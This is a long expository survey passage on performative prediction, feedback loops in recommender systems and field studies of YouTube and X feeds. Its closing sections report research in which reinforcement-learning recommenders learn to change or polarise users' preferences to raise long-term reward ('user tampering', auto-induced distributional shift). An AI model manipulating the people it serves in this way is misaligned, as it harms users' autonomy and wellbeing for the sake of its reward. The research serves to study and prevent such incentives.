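Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The population must respond gradually. A model change of size *s* can shift the population by at most *εs*, where the shift is the average distance that cases would have to move to turn one population into the other.
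- The loss must be strongly convex. It curves upwards at a rate of at least *γ*, so there is always one clearly best model for a given population.
- The loss must be smooth. Its slope changes at a rate of at most *β* as the model or the data change.

If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one:

distance after retraining ≤ (*εβ*/*γ*) × distance before

For the coin, *β* and *γ* are both 2 and *ε* is 0.2, so each round cuts the distance to a fifth. If we start from the static solution, the distance falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

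This version of the theorem assumes that the forecaster sees the whole population each time. With a limited sample, retraining ends up near the stable model, not exactly on it. The sample size the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of details recorded about each case.

If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Suppose the loss is *yθ*, which is linear in *θ* and so not strongly convex. Let *θ* range from −1 to 1, and let the outcome *y* be *εθ*. If *y* is positive, the best model is −1. That makes *y* negative, so the best model becomes 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever, however small *ε* is. If the loss is not smooth, a slight change in the data can greatly change which model is best. And if *ε* is at least *γ*/*β*, the population may change so much in response to each new model that retraining never converges.

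A sudden response can mean that no stable model exists. For example, a school might predict a single chance of dropping out for all its students and help them whenever it is above 50 percent. Suppose this help always works and every student drops out without it. If the school predicts 0, the students drop out, and retraining raises the prediction to 100 percent. Everyone then gets help and stays, so retraining lowers it to 0 again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example. Such cut-offs are common in practice, so gradual response is a strong assumption. The bank's cut-off at 15 percent also violates this assumption, but it produces two stable models.

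### Settling on the worst model

The original theory also showed that stable and optimal models can't be further apart than 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* measures how strongly the loss reacts to the data, which suggested that stability was a reasonable substitute for optimality. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found that this limit can be too loose to be informative, and that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

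Their example is algebraic, but it fits a bank deciding how much to lend in one town. The bank lends an amount *θ*, from 0 to a maximum of 1. The town's economy depends on this lending, so the return on each unit lent is *z* = 0.75*θ*. The bank's costs are *θ*²/2, and its profit is *θz* − *θ*²/2. Each year it chooses the amount that would have earned the most at last year's return, which is *θ* = *z*.

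| Year | Amount lent | Profit if last year's return had continued | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.089 | 0.044 |

Each cut in lending looks like an improvement when judged by the latest data, but it leaves the bank and the town worse off. Lending shrinks towards zero, the only stable policy and the least profitable. The bank could have earned 0.25 every year if it had kept lending the maximum.

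In this example *β* and *γ* are both 1 and *ε* is 0.75. The same thing happens for any *ε* between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*. The convergence theorem still applies in that range, so retraining reliably reaches the worst result. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears their own ideas repeated but can't tell whether those ideas make sense outside it.

When *ε* is below *γ*/(2*β*) and the population's response meets a further condition, performative risk is bowl-shaped, and standard search methods can find its lowest point. For some kinds of response, this is true however strong the effect is. Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how the population responds to different models, then choosing the best model under that estimate. This would rescue the town, because the bank would discover that its own lending raises returns. But a lender can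 learn how people respond only by trying different models on them. The same method would also find the exaggerated forecast in the coin example.

### Measuring a firm's power to steer

A small lender can't steer borrowers much if they can easily go elsewhere. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this in 2022, which they called performative power. It is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

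PP = max over *a* of the average of |*z*₀(*q*) − *z*ₐ(*q*)|

Here *z*₀(*q*) is the outcome for person or search *q* under the current algorithm, and *z*ₐ(*q*) is the outcome under an alternative *a*. An investigator has to choose which outcomes and alternatives to include, and a firm's level of power depends on those choices.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power in web search. Its question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had pushed rival price-comparison sites down its results and given its own service a prominent box. The European Union's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024.

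For the experiment, 85 people installed a browser extension that could rearrange a search results page before it appeared. For each search, the extension randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. It recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months, nearly 99 percent of them on Google.

Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. Adding advertisements and shopping boxes as well reduced them further. On pages where Google would normally show a shopping box, adding advertisements and boxes and moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 66 percent, compared with what it would have received without any of these changes.

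Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes how to use such a figure to estimate power over another business. Suppose 80 percent of a shopping site's visitors come from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two places. If demotion reduces these clicks by about 53 percent, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the site's traffic. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues get the 53 percent by assuming the effect is somewhat smaller for second place. The other two figures are also illustrative, so the result does not measure any particular site.

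The experiment also found something close to the bank's two self-confirming predictions. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked pages by raw clicks, the clicks would therefore support almost any of these orders, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of them as close to performatively stable. Only the random swaps revealed that Google's order still contained real information. Google's top result attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

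The participants were volunteers whom the researchers contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The study included only about 600 searches on Bing. It also looked at how rankings change clicks but not at how those clicks change later rankings. The study is still strong evidence that at least one real system has the large effects on behaviour that the theory assumes.

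### Stability turns out to be easy

Long before machine learning, economists asked whether a public forecast could be right if people reacted to it. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can still match the outcome it influences, but they did not provide an efficient way to find such a forecast.

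*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a method for producing calibrated forecasts, meaning that events forecast at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. The forecasts can be calibrated within many groups at once. The method works however outcomes respond to the forecasts, provided that the forecasts don't change the details they are based on. It learns from past errors and then picks at random among the forecasting rules it has used. For yes-or-no outcomes, the forecasts are also stable.

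Perdomo then shows that this may be worth little. Suppose an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is at most 50 percent, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and slightly above it will be almost perfectly calibrated. But these forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their performative risk is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent each have a risk of only 0.01, because they make the event happen 1 percent and 99 percent of the time, respectively. If the event is a default, a forecaster concerned only with accuracy therefore has no reason to choose the forecast that leads to fewer defaults.

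Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed the remaining restrictions on how people respond, allowing predictions to change both the outcomes and the details recorded about people. A single stable model may not exist, and they cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one can be computationally intractable even if it does. They instead use a random mixture of models.

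The proof relies on regret, which is the extra loss from a sequence of models compared with the best single model in hindsight. Many standard learning methods keep regret small enough that the average per round goes to zero. If such a method produces *T* models, choosing one at random for each case gives a mixture that is stable to within

total regret / *T*

For squared error, this gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T*.

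In the school example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round gives predictions of 0, 100, 50, 67, 50 and 60 percent, converging on 50. About half the students get help and half drop out. No fixed prediction would do noticeably better on this record, so the school has no reason to change its method.

Farina and Perdomo say that their result helps explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true if "runaway" means that developers keep having to replace the model. But in the urn model of predictive policing, "runaway" meant that patrols piled up in one area. Sending every patrol to that area is stable when the records contain only crimes that patrols discover, because all the recorded crimes will come from there. Selective labels can make a lender's refusal of a whole group stable in the same way, and critics of feedback loops are worried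 about both of these stable end states.

### Good for whom?

A stable model fits the data it helped create, but the resulting state may still be bad. In the school example, if the model predicts a 50 percent chance of dropping out for every student, nobody gets help and everyone drops out. If it predicts 51 percent, everyone gets help and stays. The performative risks are 0.25 and 0.2601, so the model under which every student drops out is optimal by a small margin. Predicting 100 percent would also keep every student in school, but it has the highest possible performative risk because every prediction would be wrong.

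Performative predictions aren't necessarily bad. Perdomo points out that people predict illness to cure it, and a warning that prevents a death will look like a mistake in the records. He suggests rethinking what the loss should measure, for example by making it depend on the outcomes themselves and not only on whether the predictions match them. A school could then minimise the number of dropouts, and a bank could count the harm of a default to the borrower. The mathematics would work just as well, but somebody would still have to decide which outcomes to pursue and whether people should have a say in being steered towards them. That question becomes more pressing with reinforcement learners, which can learn by trial and error how to steer people.

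The original framework also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same population. This is doubtful for lending. A bank that returns to its old model after ten years of refusals won't immediately get back the businesses that closed or the applicants who gave up.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj relaxed this assumption in 2022 by letting the population move only part of the way in each round:

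*D*ₜ = (1 − *α*)*D*ₜ₋₁ + *αD*(*θ*ₜ)

If *α* is 0.1, a one-round trial would show a tenth of a model's eventual effect, and a ten-round trial would show only about 65 percent. A bank could therefore test a harmful policy, see little change and adopt it.

Farina and Perdomo go further and allow the population to depend in any way on the whole history of models. They guarantee that, on average, no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that actually appeared. This guarantee doesn't account for how a different model would have changed that data. The bank's retreat from the town satisfies it, because returns fall so low as lending dries up that no fixed amount of lending would have earned noticeably more per year at those returns.

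## Recommender systems and their users' tastes

Critics of recommender systems often conflate three claims: that recommendations distort the record of what people like, that they narrow what people watch and read, and that they change what people want or believe. For example, moving a search result up the page gets it more clicks, but those clicks don't show whether anyone's interests have changed.

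Suppose a viewer likes cooking and football equally and watches half of whatever a video site shows her. The site shows her eight cooking videos and two football videos, so she watches four and one. From the log, she now appears to prefer cooking by four to one, and her viewing is narrower than it would have been with an even mix. Her tastes may not have changed. If the site later shows her five videos of each kind and she watches equal numbers, they probably haven't. If she still watches mostly cooking, the recommendations may have changed what she wants.

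To measure how much a recommender distorts its users' choices, a site has to vary what it shows for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Counting clicks is not enough. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Studies that count such clicks attribute roughly 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity and revenue to recommenders, which is probably too much.

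To show that a recommender narrows consumption, researchers need to know what the same people would have watched without it, since interests can narrow by themselves. To show that it changes wants or beliefs, they need a measure that doesn't depend on what the system recommends, such as a survey. Even then, the change is part of a feedback loop only if it affects later recommendations.

### A simulation with fixed tastes

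Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Each item has a fixed value, or utility, for each user, who knows on average 98 percent of it before choosing. Ten new items arrive at every step, and each user picks one item that she hasn't had before. She chooses the item with the highest score:

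score = known utility × *n*^(−0.8)

where *n* is the item's position in her list. The multiplier is 1 for the first item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth. She will therefore pick the first item over the tenth unless the tenth is worth more than 6.3 times as much to her.

Chaney and colleagues tested four common kinds of recommender, which ranked items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends had chosen, or by patterns across all users' choices (matrix factorisation). For comparison, they ran a random recommender and an ideal one that ranked items by their true utility.

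The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number that either had consumed. If two users have each consumed ten items and share five, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers compared this figure with the one for the same two users under the ideal recommender, because people with similar tastes should consume some of the same items.

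When each of the four recommenders was trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than they did under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When retrained at every step, all four made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing. The users whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's also tended to lose the most utility compared with the ideal.

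This supports the claims about distorted records and narrower consumption, but not the one about changed tastes, because the model holds tastes fixed. The loss of utility is measured against a recommender that knows exactly what everyone will enjoy, so it doesn't show that users would be better off with no recommendations.

Chaney and colleagues report that the result also held for other position multipliers. But if users ignored position altogether, they would pick nearly the same items under every retrained recommender, and the excess similarity would disappear. The search experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that people do favour items near the top. The size of the effect on a real site would depend on how far its users scroll and whether they also find things elsewhere.

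The distortion also affects how researchers test recommenders. Many use public data from MovieLens, a research site that recommends films based on the choices of similar users. Chaney and colleagues warn that a new recommender will probably score better on these data if it works like the MovieLens recommender, because MovieLens influenced which films people watched. In a preliminary trial, they found that reweighting the data could raise utility and reduce the excess similarity.

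### A simulation where interests can run away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses a model in which users' tastes can change. It distinguishes an echo chamber, in which repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a person's interest, from a filter bubble, in which a system shows a limited selection. The model represents a user's interest in an item as a number *μ*, positive if the user likes the item and negative if she doesn't. The paper calls interest degenerate if it can move any distance from its starting value.

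In the simplest version of their model, every time the user sees the item, her interest changes according to

next *μ* = (1 + *k*) × *μ* + *b*

This equation has the same form as the one for the gap in credit scores between two towns. If *k* is between −2 and 0, her interest settles at −*b*/*k*. If *k* is above 0, her interest almost always grows exponentially. Suppose *b* is 0 and a recommender shows the same thing to two users whose interest starts at 1. After 50 viewings, a user whose *k* is 0.1 will be obsessed, with an interest of 117, and a user whose *k* is −0.1 will be bored, with an interest of 0.005.

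Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user who sees five items at a time from a pool of 100. If she clicks on an item, her interest in it rises by *δ*, and if she ignores it, her interest falls by *δ*. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−*μ*)), so the average change from one viewing is

*δ* × (2/(1 + e^(−*μ*)) − 1)

At *μ* = 1, the user clicks 73 percent of the time and her interest rises by 0.46*δ* on average. At *μ* = −1, it falls by the same amount. As long as *δ* is positive, likes and dislikes both grow stronger on average each time the item appears, whatever the reason for showing it.

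Over 5,000 steps, users' interests moved most slowly when the system chose items at random. They moved faster under two standard bandit algorithms, which learned from clicks, and faster still under a system that was given the user's exact current interests. They moved fastest under a system that was told which interests would grow most quickly and showed those items. Every system except the random one soon narrowed its selection to about five items.

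More accurate predictions therefore made the problem worse, but only because the user's interests already tended to drift without limit. Jiang and colleagues say that the recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that depends on the user. They also claim that interest in every item in the simulation tends to drift this way, but that doesn't follow from their formula. They drew *δ* at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. When *δ* is negative, a click makes the user less interested, and under the formula her interest moves back towards zero.

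Jiang and colleagues recommend that a site keep exploring at random and add new items at a steady rate or faster, so that no item has to appear endlessly. This stopped the runaway for the random recommender and both bandit algorithms, but not for the two systems with perfect knowledge. It is also unclear how a site would know that it needed this remedy, because users who get bored would not need it and, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can observe users' interests directly.

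### Replicating a simulation and adding creators

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) built *T-RECS*, open-source software for running such simulations with interchangeable users, items, recommenders and creators. They had surveyed 15 earlier simulation studies and found that researchers had written their own software for 12 of them. The studies of filter bubbles each defined the term differently, which made their results hard to compare.

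To test their software, Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender. The pattern was similar to the original's, with much more homogenisation when the recommenders were retrained repeatedly. But the description did not specify important details, such as whether a new item could appear in a user's list more than once, so Lucherini and colleagues tried many versions and kept the one whose results were closest to the original's. This shows that the result is reproducible, but it is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt would have been.

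They then added creators, who make new items and shift towards whichever of their earlier items users chose. Each creator made a wide variety of items at first, but all of them specialised over time. This happened even when the system recommended items at random, though creators specialised further when it ranked items by popularity or by friends' choices.

In Lucherini and colleagues' model, creators narrow their work if they make more of what people chose last time, even without personalised recommendations. Together, specialised creators can still offer users a wide choice, and the researchers don't claim that specialisation is bad. Results also differed widely between runs of the model.

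*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that researchers should hold simulations of recommenders to the standards of empirical experiments, because varied methods and poor reporting have made their results hard to interpret or generalise. Better reporting would help readers see which assumptions produced a result, but only evidence from real users can show whether people get obsessed or bored.

### YouTube with and without its recommendations

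Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers towards ever more extreme videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested whether the recommender makes people's viewing more partisan than it would otherwise be. They chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, which covered October 2021 to December 2022. Most came from the small group that watched a lot of far-right content, and 32 came from people who watched mainly centrist content.

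For each history, four automated accounts, or bots, first watched the same 60 videos as the real person. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The other three picked from YouTube's recommendations: one took the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real person had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It barely changed over the 60 videos, so the bots did not drift towards extremes.

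In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bot's history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with the longer history.

These results count against the claim that YouTube's recommender was pushing viewers to extremes in this period. They don't cover the years before YouTube substantially changed the recommender in 2019. They also can't show how recommendations affect tastes, because bots don't have tastes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between a person's viewing and the bots' viewing as a measure of the person's own preferences. But years of earlier recommendations may have partly shaped those preferences, and some of the videos in the person's viewing history may have been recommended.

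Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), including Chaney and Stewart from the earlier simulation, studied people instead of bots in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube, altering its recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes". Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

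More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on participants' attitudes. This is good evidence that a single session of slanted recommendations does not make most people much more extreme, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of using YouTube every day for years.

### Changing the feed on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change reduced people's use of the platforms and substantially altered the political content they saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

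One explanation is that the algorithms had little political effect. Another is that they had already had an effect that turning them off did not undo. The experiment by Guess and colleagues can't distinguish the two because it only tested turning the algorithms off.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both directions on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed before the study. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds, paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who kept theirs.

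| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed any political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

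All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant except the last, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. None of the effects of switching it off was significant. On a combined measure of political opinions, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), a small shift compared with how much people's answers vary. Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

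Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The difference was much larger for posts from news organisations, which made up 11.3 percent of the algorithmic feed and 26.7 percent of the chronological one. Either difference could have affected opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra conservative posts alone were responsible.

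### Whether the effect lasted

A feed algorithm can influence what people see even after they stop using it, because it can change which accounts they follow. If someone follows an activist whose post the algorithm showed her, she will keep seeing that activist's posts in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by examining the chronological feeds that people would have seen after the experiment. Among people who had started with a chronological feed, these later feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who had kept the chronological feed.

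This is evidence of a dynamic effect, since the algorithm changed a list that helps determine what people see later. It agrees with earlier findings about Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature. *COPF* (Li and Zou, 2026) cites research by Su and colleagues, who found that the feature led more people to connect with friends of friends and increased the advantage of popular accounts.

The evidence that opinions lasted is less direct, because Gauthier and colleagues compared two groups that had chosen different feeds before the study, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The contrast between switching on and switching off remained after adjusting for such differences. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers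 couldn't measure, such as their desire for control over what they see.

Neither switch significantly affected party identification or affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). In its summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues.

Changes to a feed can nevertheless quickly alter users' hostility. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged volunteers' feeds on X for a week. The extension identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and showed people either more or less of them, which affected how they felt about the opposing party. Because the researchers chose the order of posts, the experiment doesn't show that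 X's own algorithm has the same effect.

### What a short experiment can miss

A slow effect may be too small to detect in a few weeks. Suppose a feed moves people's opinions by 0.005 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks the total would be 0.035, which an experiment as precise as the one on X would usually miss. After five years it would be 1.3, a very large change.

But this calculation assumes that the weekly effects add up. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, the total will never exceed 0.05 standard deviations. A seven-week experiment that found nothing would be compatible with both cases, and with no effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite longer studies, which followed YouTube users for many months and found that their consumption of radical content did not increase on average. This is some evidence against steady escalation in viewing, but not against a slow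 change in beliefs.

Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds can also miss effects on a whole population. Suppose an algorithm rewards angry posts, so creators write more of them, and everyone on the platform becomes 10 points more hostile on a 100-point scale. People with a chronological feed still follow those creators and talk to other users. An experiment would compare two groups that are both 10 points more hostile and find no difference. In Lucherini and colleagues' model, creators respond to users in a similar way, and an experiment on a few users would barely change the creators' incentives.

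For these reasons, a null result does not prove that a platform is harmless. The same reasons would apply equally to a platform with no long-term effect, or to one that slowly made people less hostile, so they are not evidence of harm. Anyone who claims that a slow or population-wide loop exists needs evidence of its steps, such as changes in whom users follow or in what creators make after a change in ranking.

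Some experiments remove the whole platform instead of changing the feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. This fits their explanation, since deactivation also removes posts from accounts that people already follow. But it removes messages from friends, news and advertisements too, so the study can't isolate the recommender's effect. A better test of a population-wide loop would assign different algorithms to whole communities with little contact between them, and follow both users and creators for years. The platforms are in the best position to run this test, and outside researchers would need access to their data to check the results.

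## Why reinforcement learning can reward changing people

A feed can shift people's opinions even if its training does not take opinions into account. With reinforcement learning, a system may also learn to change people because they bring in more reward once changed. A training objective creates an incentive to influence people or their environment if changing them raises the score, even if neither the system nor its designers intend the change.

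The argument that recommenders trained this way could steer their users rests on four premises:

- The system's actions can change its users.
- Changed users can bring in more reward.
- The training objective counts that later reward.
- Training can find a strategy that exploits this.

If any of these is false, the system may still change people, but its training has not taught it to.

### Two videos

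Suppose a site can repeatedly show a user either video series A or video series B. Series A earns 1 unit of reward, say a minute of viewing, at every step. Series B earns 0.6 units the first time and 1.3 at each later step, because the first showing changes the user.

| Steps counted | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.3 |

A is better over one or two steps, and B is better from the third. Starting with B costs 0.4, and each later step returns an extra 0.3. With a planning horizon of *H* steps, B therefore wins if

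0.3 × (*H* − 1) > 0.4

A larger initial loss of reward only delays the switch. If the first showing of B lost 40 units of reward instead of 0.4, B would still earn more in total over 135 steps. Discounting can prevent the switch, but only if it is steep. With the original loss of 0.4 and no limit on the number of steps, B earns more discounted reward whenever the discount factor is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

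*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version. In its theorem, a particular action permanently replaces a user's set of preferences with another. If the system can then earn more reward per step on average than it ever could without the change, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

The theorem depends on the change being permanent. If the effect of B wore off after one step, the site would earn 0.6, 1.3, 0.6, 1.3 and so on. That averages 0.95, so A would earn more over any horizon.

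### Whether users change and whether it pays

Field evidence that what a platform shows people can change them is mixed. Switching on X's algorithmic feed moved people's political opinions slightly, while a session of slanted videos on an imitation of YouTube had no detectable effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites other studies in which changes to what people saw affected their moods, beliefs or preferences. A small effect might still influence what an algorithm learns, because a large platform trains on data from far more people than an experiment can recruit.

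An algorithm can also improve its predictions without changing anyone's opinions, if it changes who uses it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news site that publishes inflammatory articles, which attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, the site's predictions improve. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, whether it changes individual users or the mix of users.

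In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest that changed users might bring in more reward because a site may have more content for some tastes than for others, and because strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. But changing a user can also lower the reward. Suppose a clickbait video earns 1.3 and leaves the user so disappointed that every later video earns 0.6. The clickbait earns more than series A over one step, but over two steps series A earns 2, while the clickbait and the video after it earn 1.9. In this case, a longer horizon removes the incentive to show clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

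A long horizon therefore favours changes in people that increase reward, which may or may not be harmful. The argument for concern depends on some harmful changes increasing reward for a long time. This is plausible for a taste that is both unhealthy and easy to satisfy, but the simulations discussed below assume it rather than measure it.

### Short-sighted learners that act as if they planned ahead

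Krueger and colleagues showed that the obvious remedy, training the system to maximise only immediate reward, can fail. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, given enough training and capacity, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. It is "pursued" if the learner actually behaves that way. For example, an incentive to drive moderate readers away may be present but hidden from a learner that gets no information about how its choices affect who comes back.

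Researchers built two "unit tests" to find out which algorithms reveal such incentives. The tests are problems so simple that a learner is unlikely to miss a revealed incentive. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for each. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number becomes exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for each gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number every time adds 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the whole error on the other, for a total of about 1.25. A learner passes the test if it does not use this strategy.

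The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Current move | Reward if the previous move was to defect | Reward if the previous move was to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With a discount factor of zero, only the current reward counts, so the learner should defect. Cooperation is a sign that the learner has responded to the effect on its next reward, which it was supposed to ignore.

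Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes every learner's settings. This outer loop often made the learners fail, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short. Although each learner still maximised only its immediate reward, those that happened to cooperate did better by the end of an interval, so the outer loop copied them.

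A second mechanism does not require the learner to look ahead. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can fail in this way without any outer loop. In three of five runs with the discount factor set to zero, it cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Most of its past defections had followed other defections and earned −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves had followed cooperation and earned 0, and this correlation could hide the advantage of defecting.

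A company could create an outer loop without noticing. Suppose it builds several short-sighted recommenders, tests each on different users for three months, and keeps the one whose users watch the most. If one of them happens to favour series B from the two-video example, the company will keep that one. It will then have selected a recommender for its long-term effect on users, although it didn't train any of the models to produce that effect.

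### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to another copy after every step. If one learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to favour the cooperator. A website might imitate this by rotating its candidate models among the same groups of users.

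With context swapping, the results of both unit tests were close to those of ordinary training, though learners in small populations with short intervals still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. The method relies on having more copies than steps in an interval, and on the copies not affecting one another. The second condition would be hard to meet on a social network, where users in different groups talk to each other.

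The remedy did not work in a more complicated simulation of news recommendations, where seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users faster and shifted their interests more overall. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained with the population-based method caused more change than the others when accuracy was above about 60 percent, and less change below that level. This suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

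Ordinary training also changed the users, because the researchers had built this effect into the simulation. The outer loop made the existing drift worse.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system with an explicitly long horizon. They define "user tampering" as a recommender manipulating users' opinions through its suggestions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement.

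A causal diagram can show the problem, using arrows to mark what affects what. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore has to include a variable for opinions that the recommender can't observe. Earlier recommendations affect these opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore the reward.

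Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if a recommender can influence these hidden opinions and would gain reward by doing so. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. Researchers can simulate that world, but a company can't create it with its real users, so the definition is hard to apply outside simulations.

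In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a Q-learning recommender chose 30 articles for each user, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on one from either of the other sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely, on average, to click on articles from their own side. The researchers based this assumption on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

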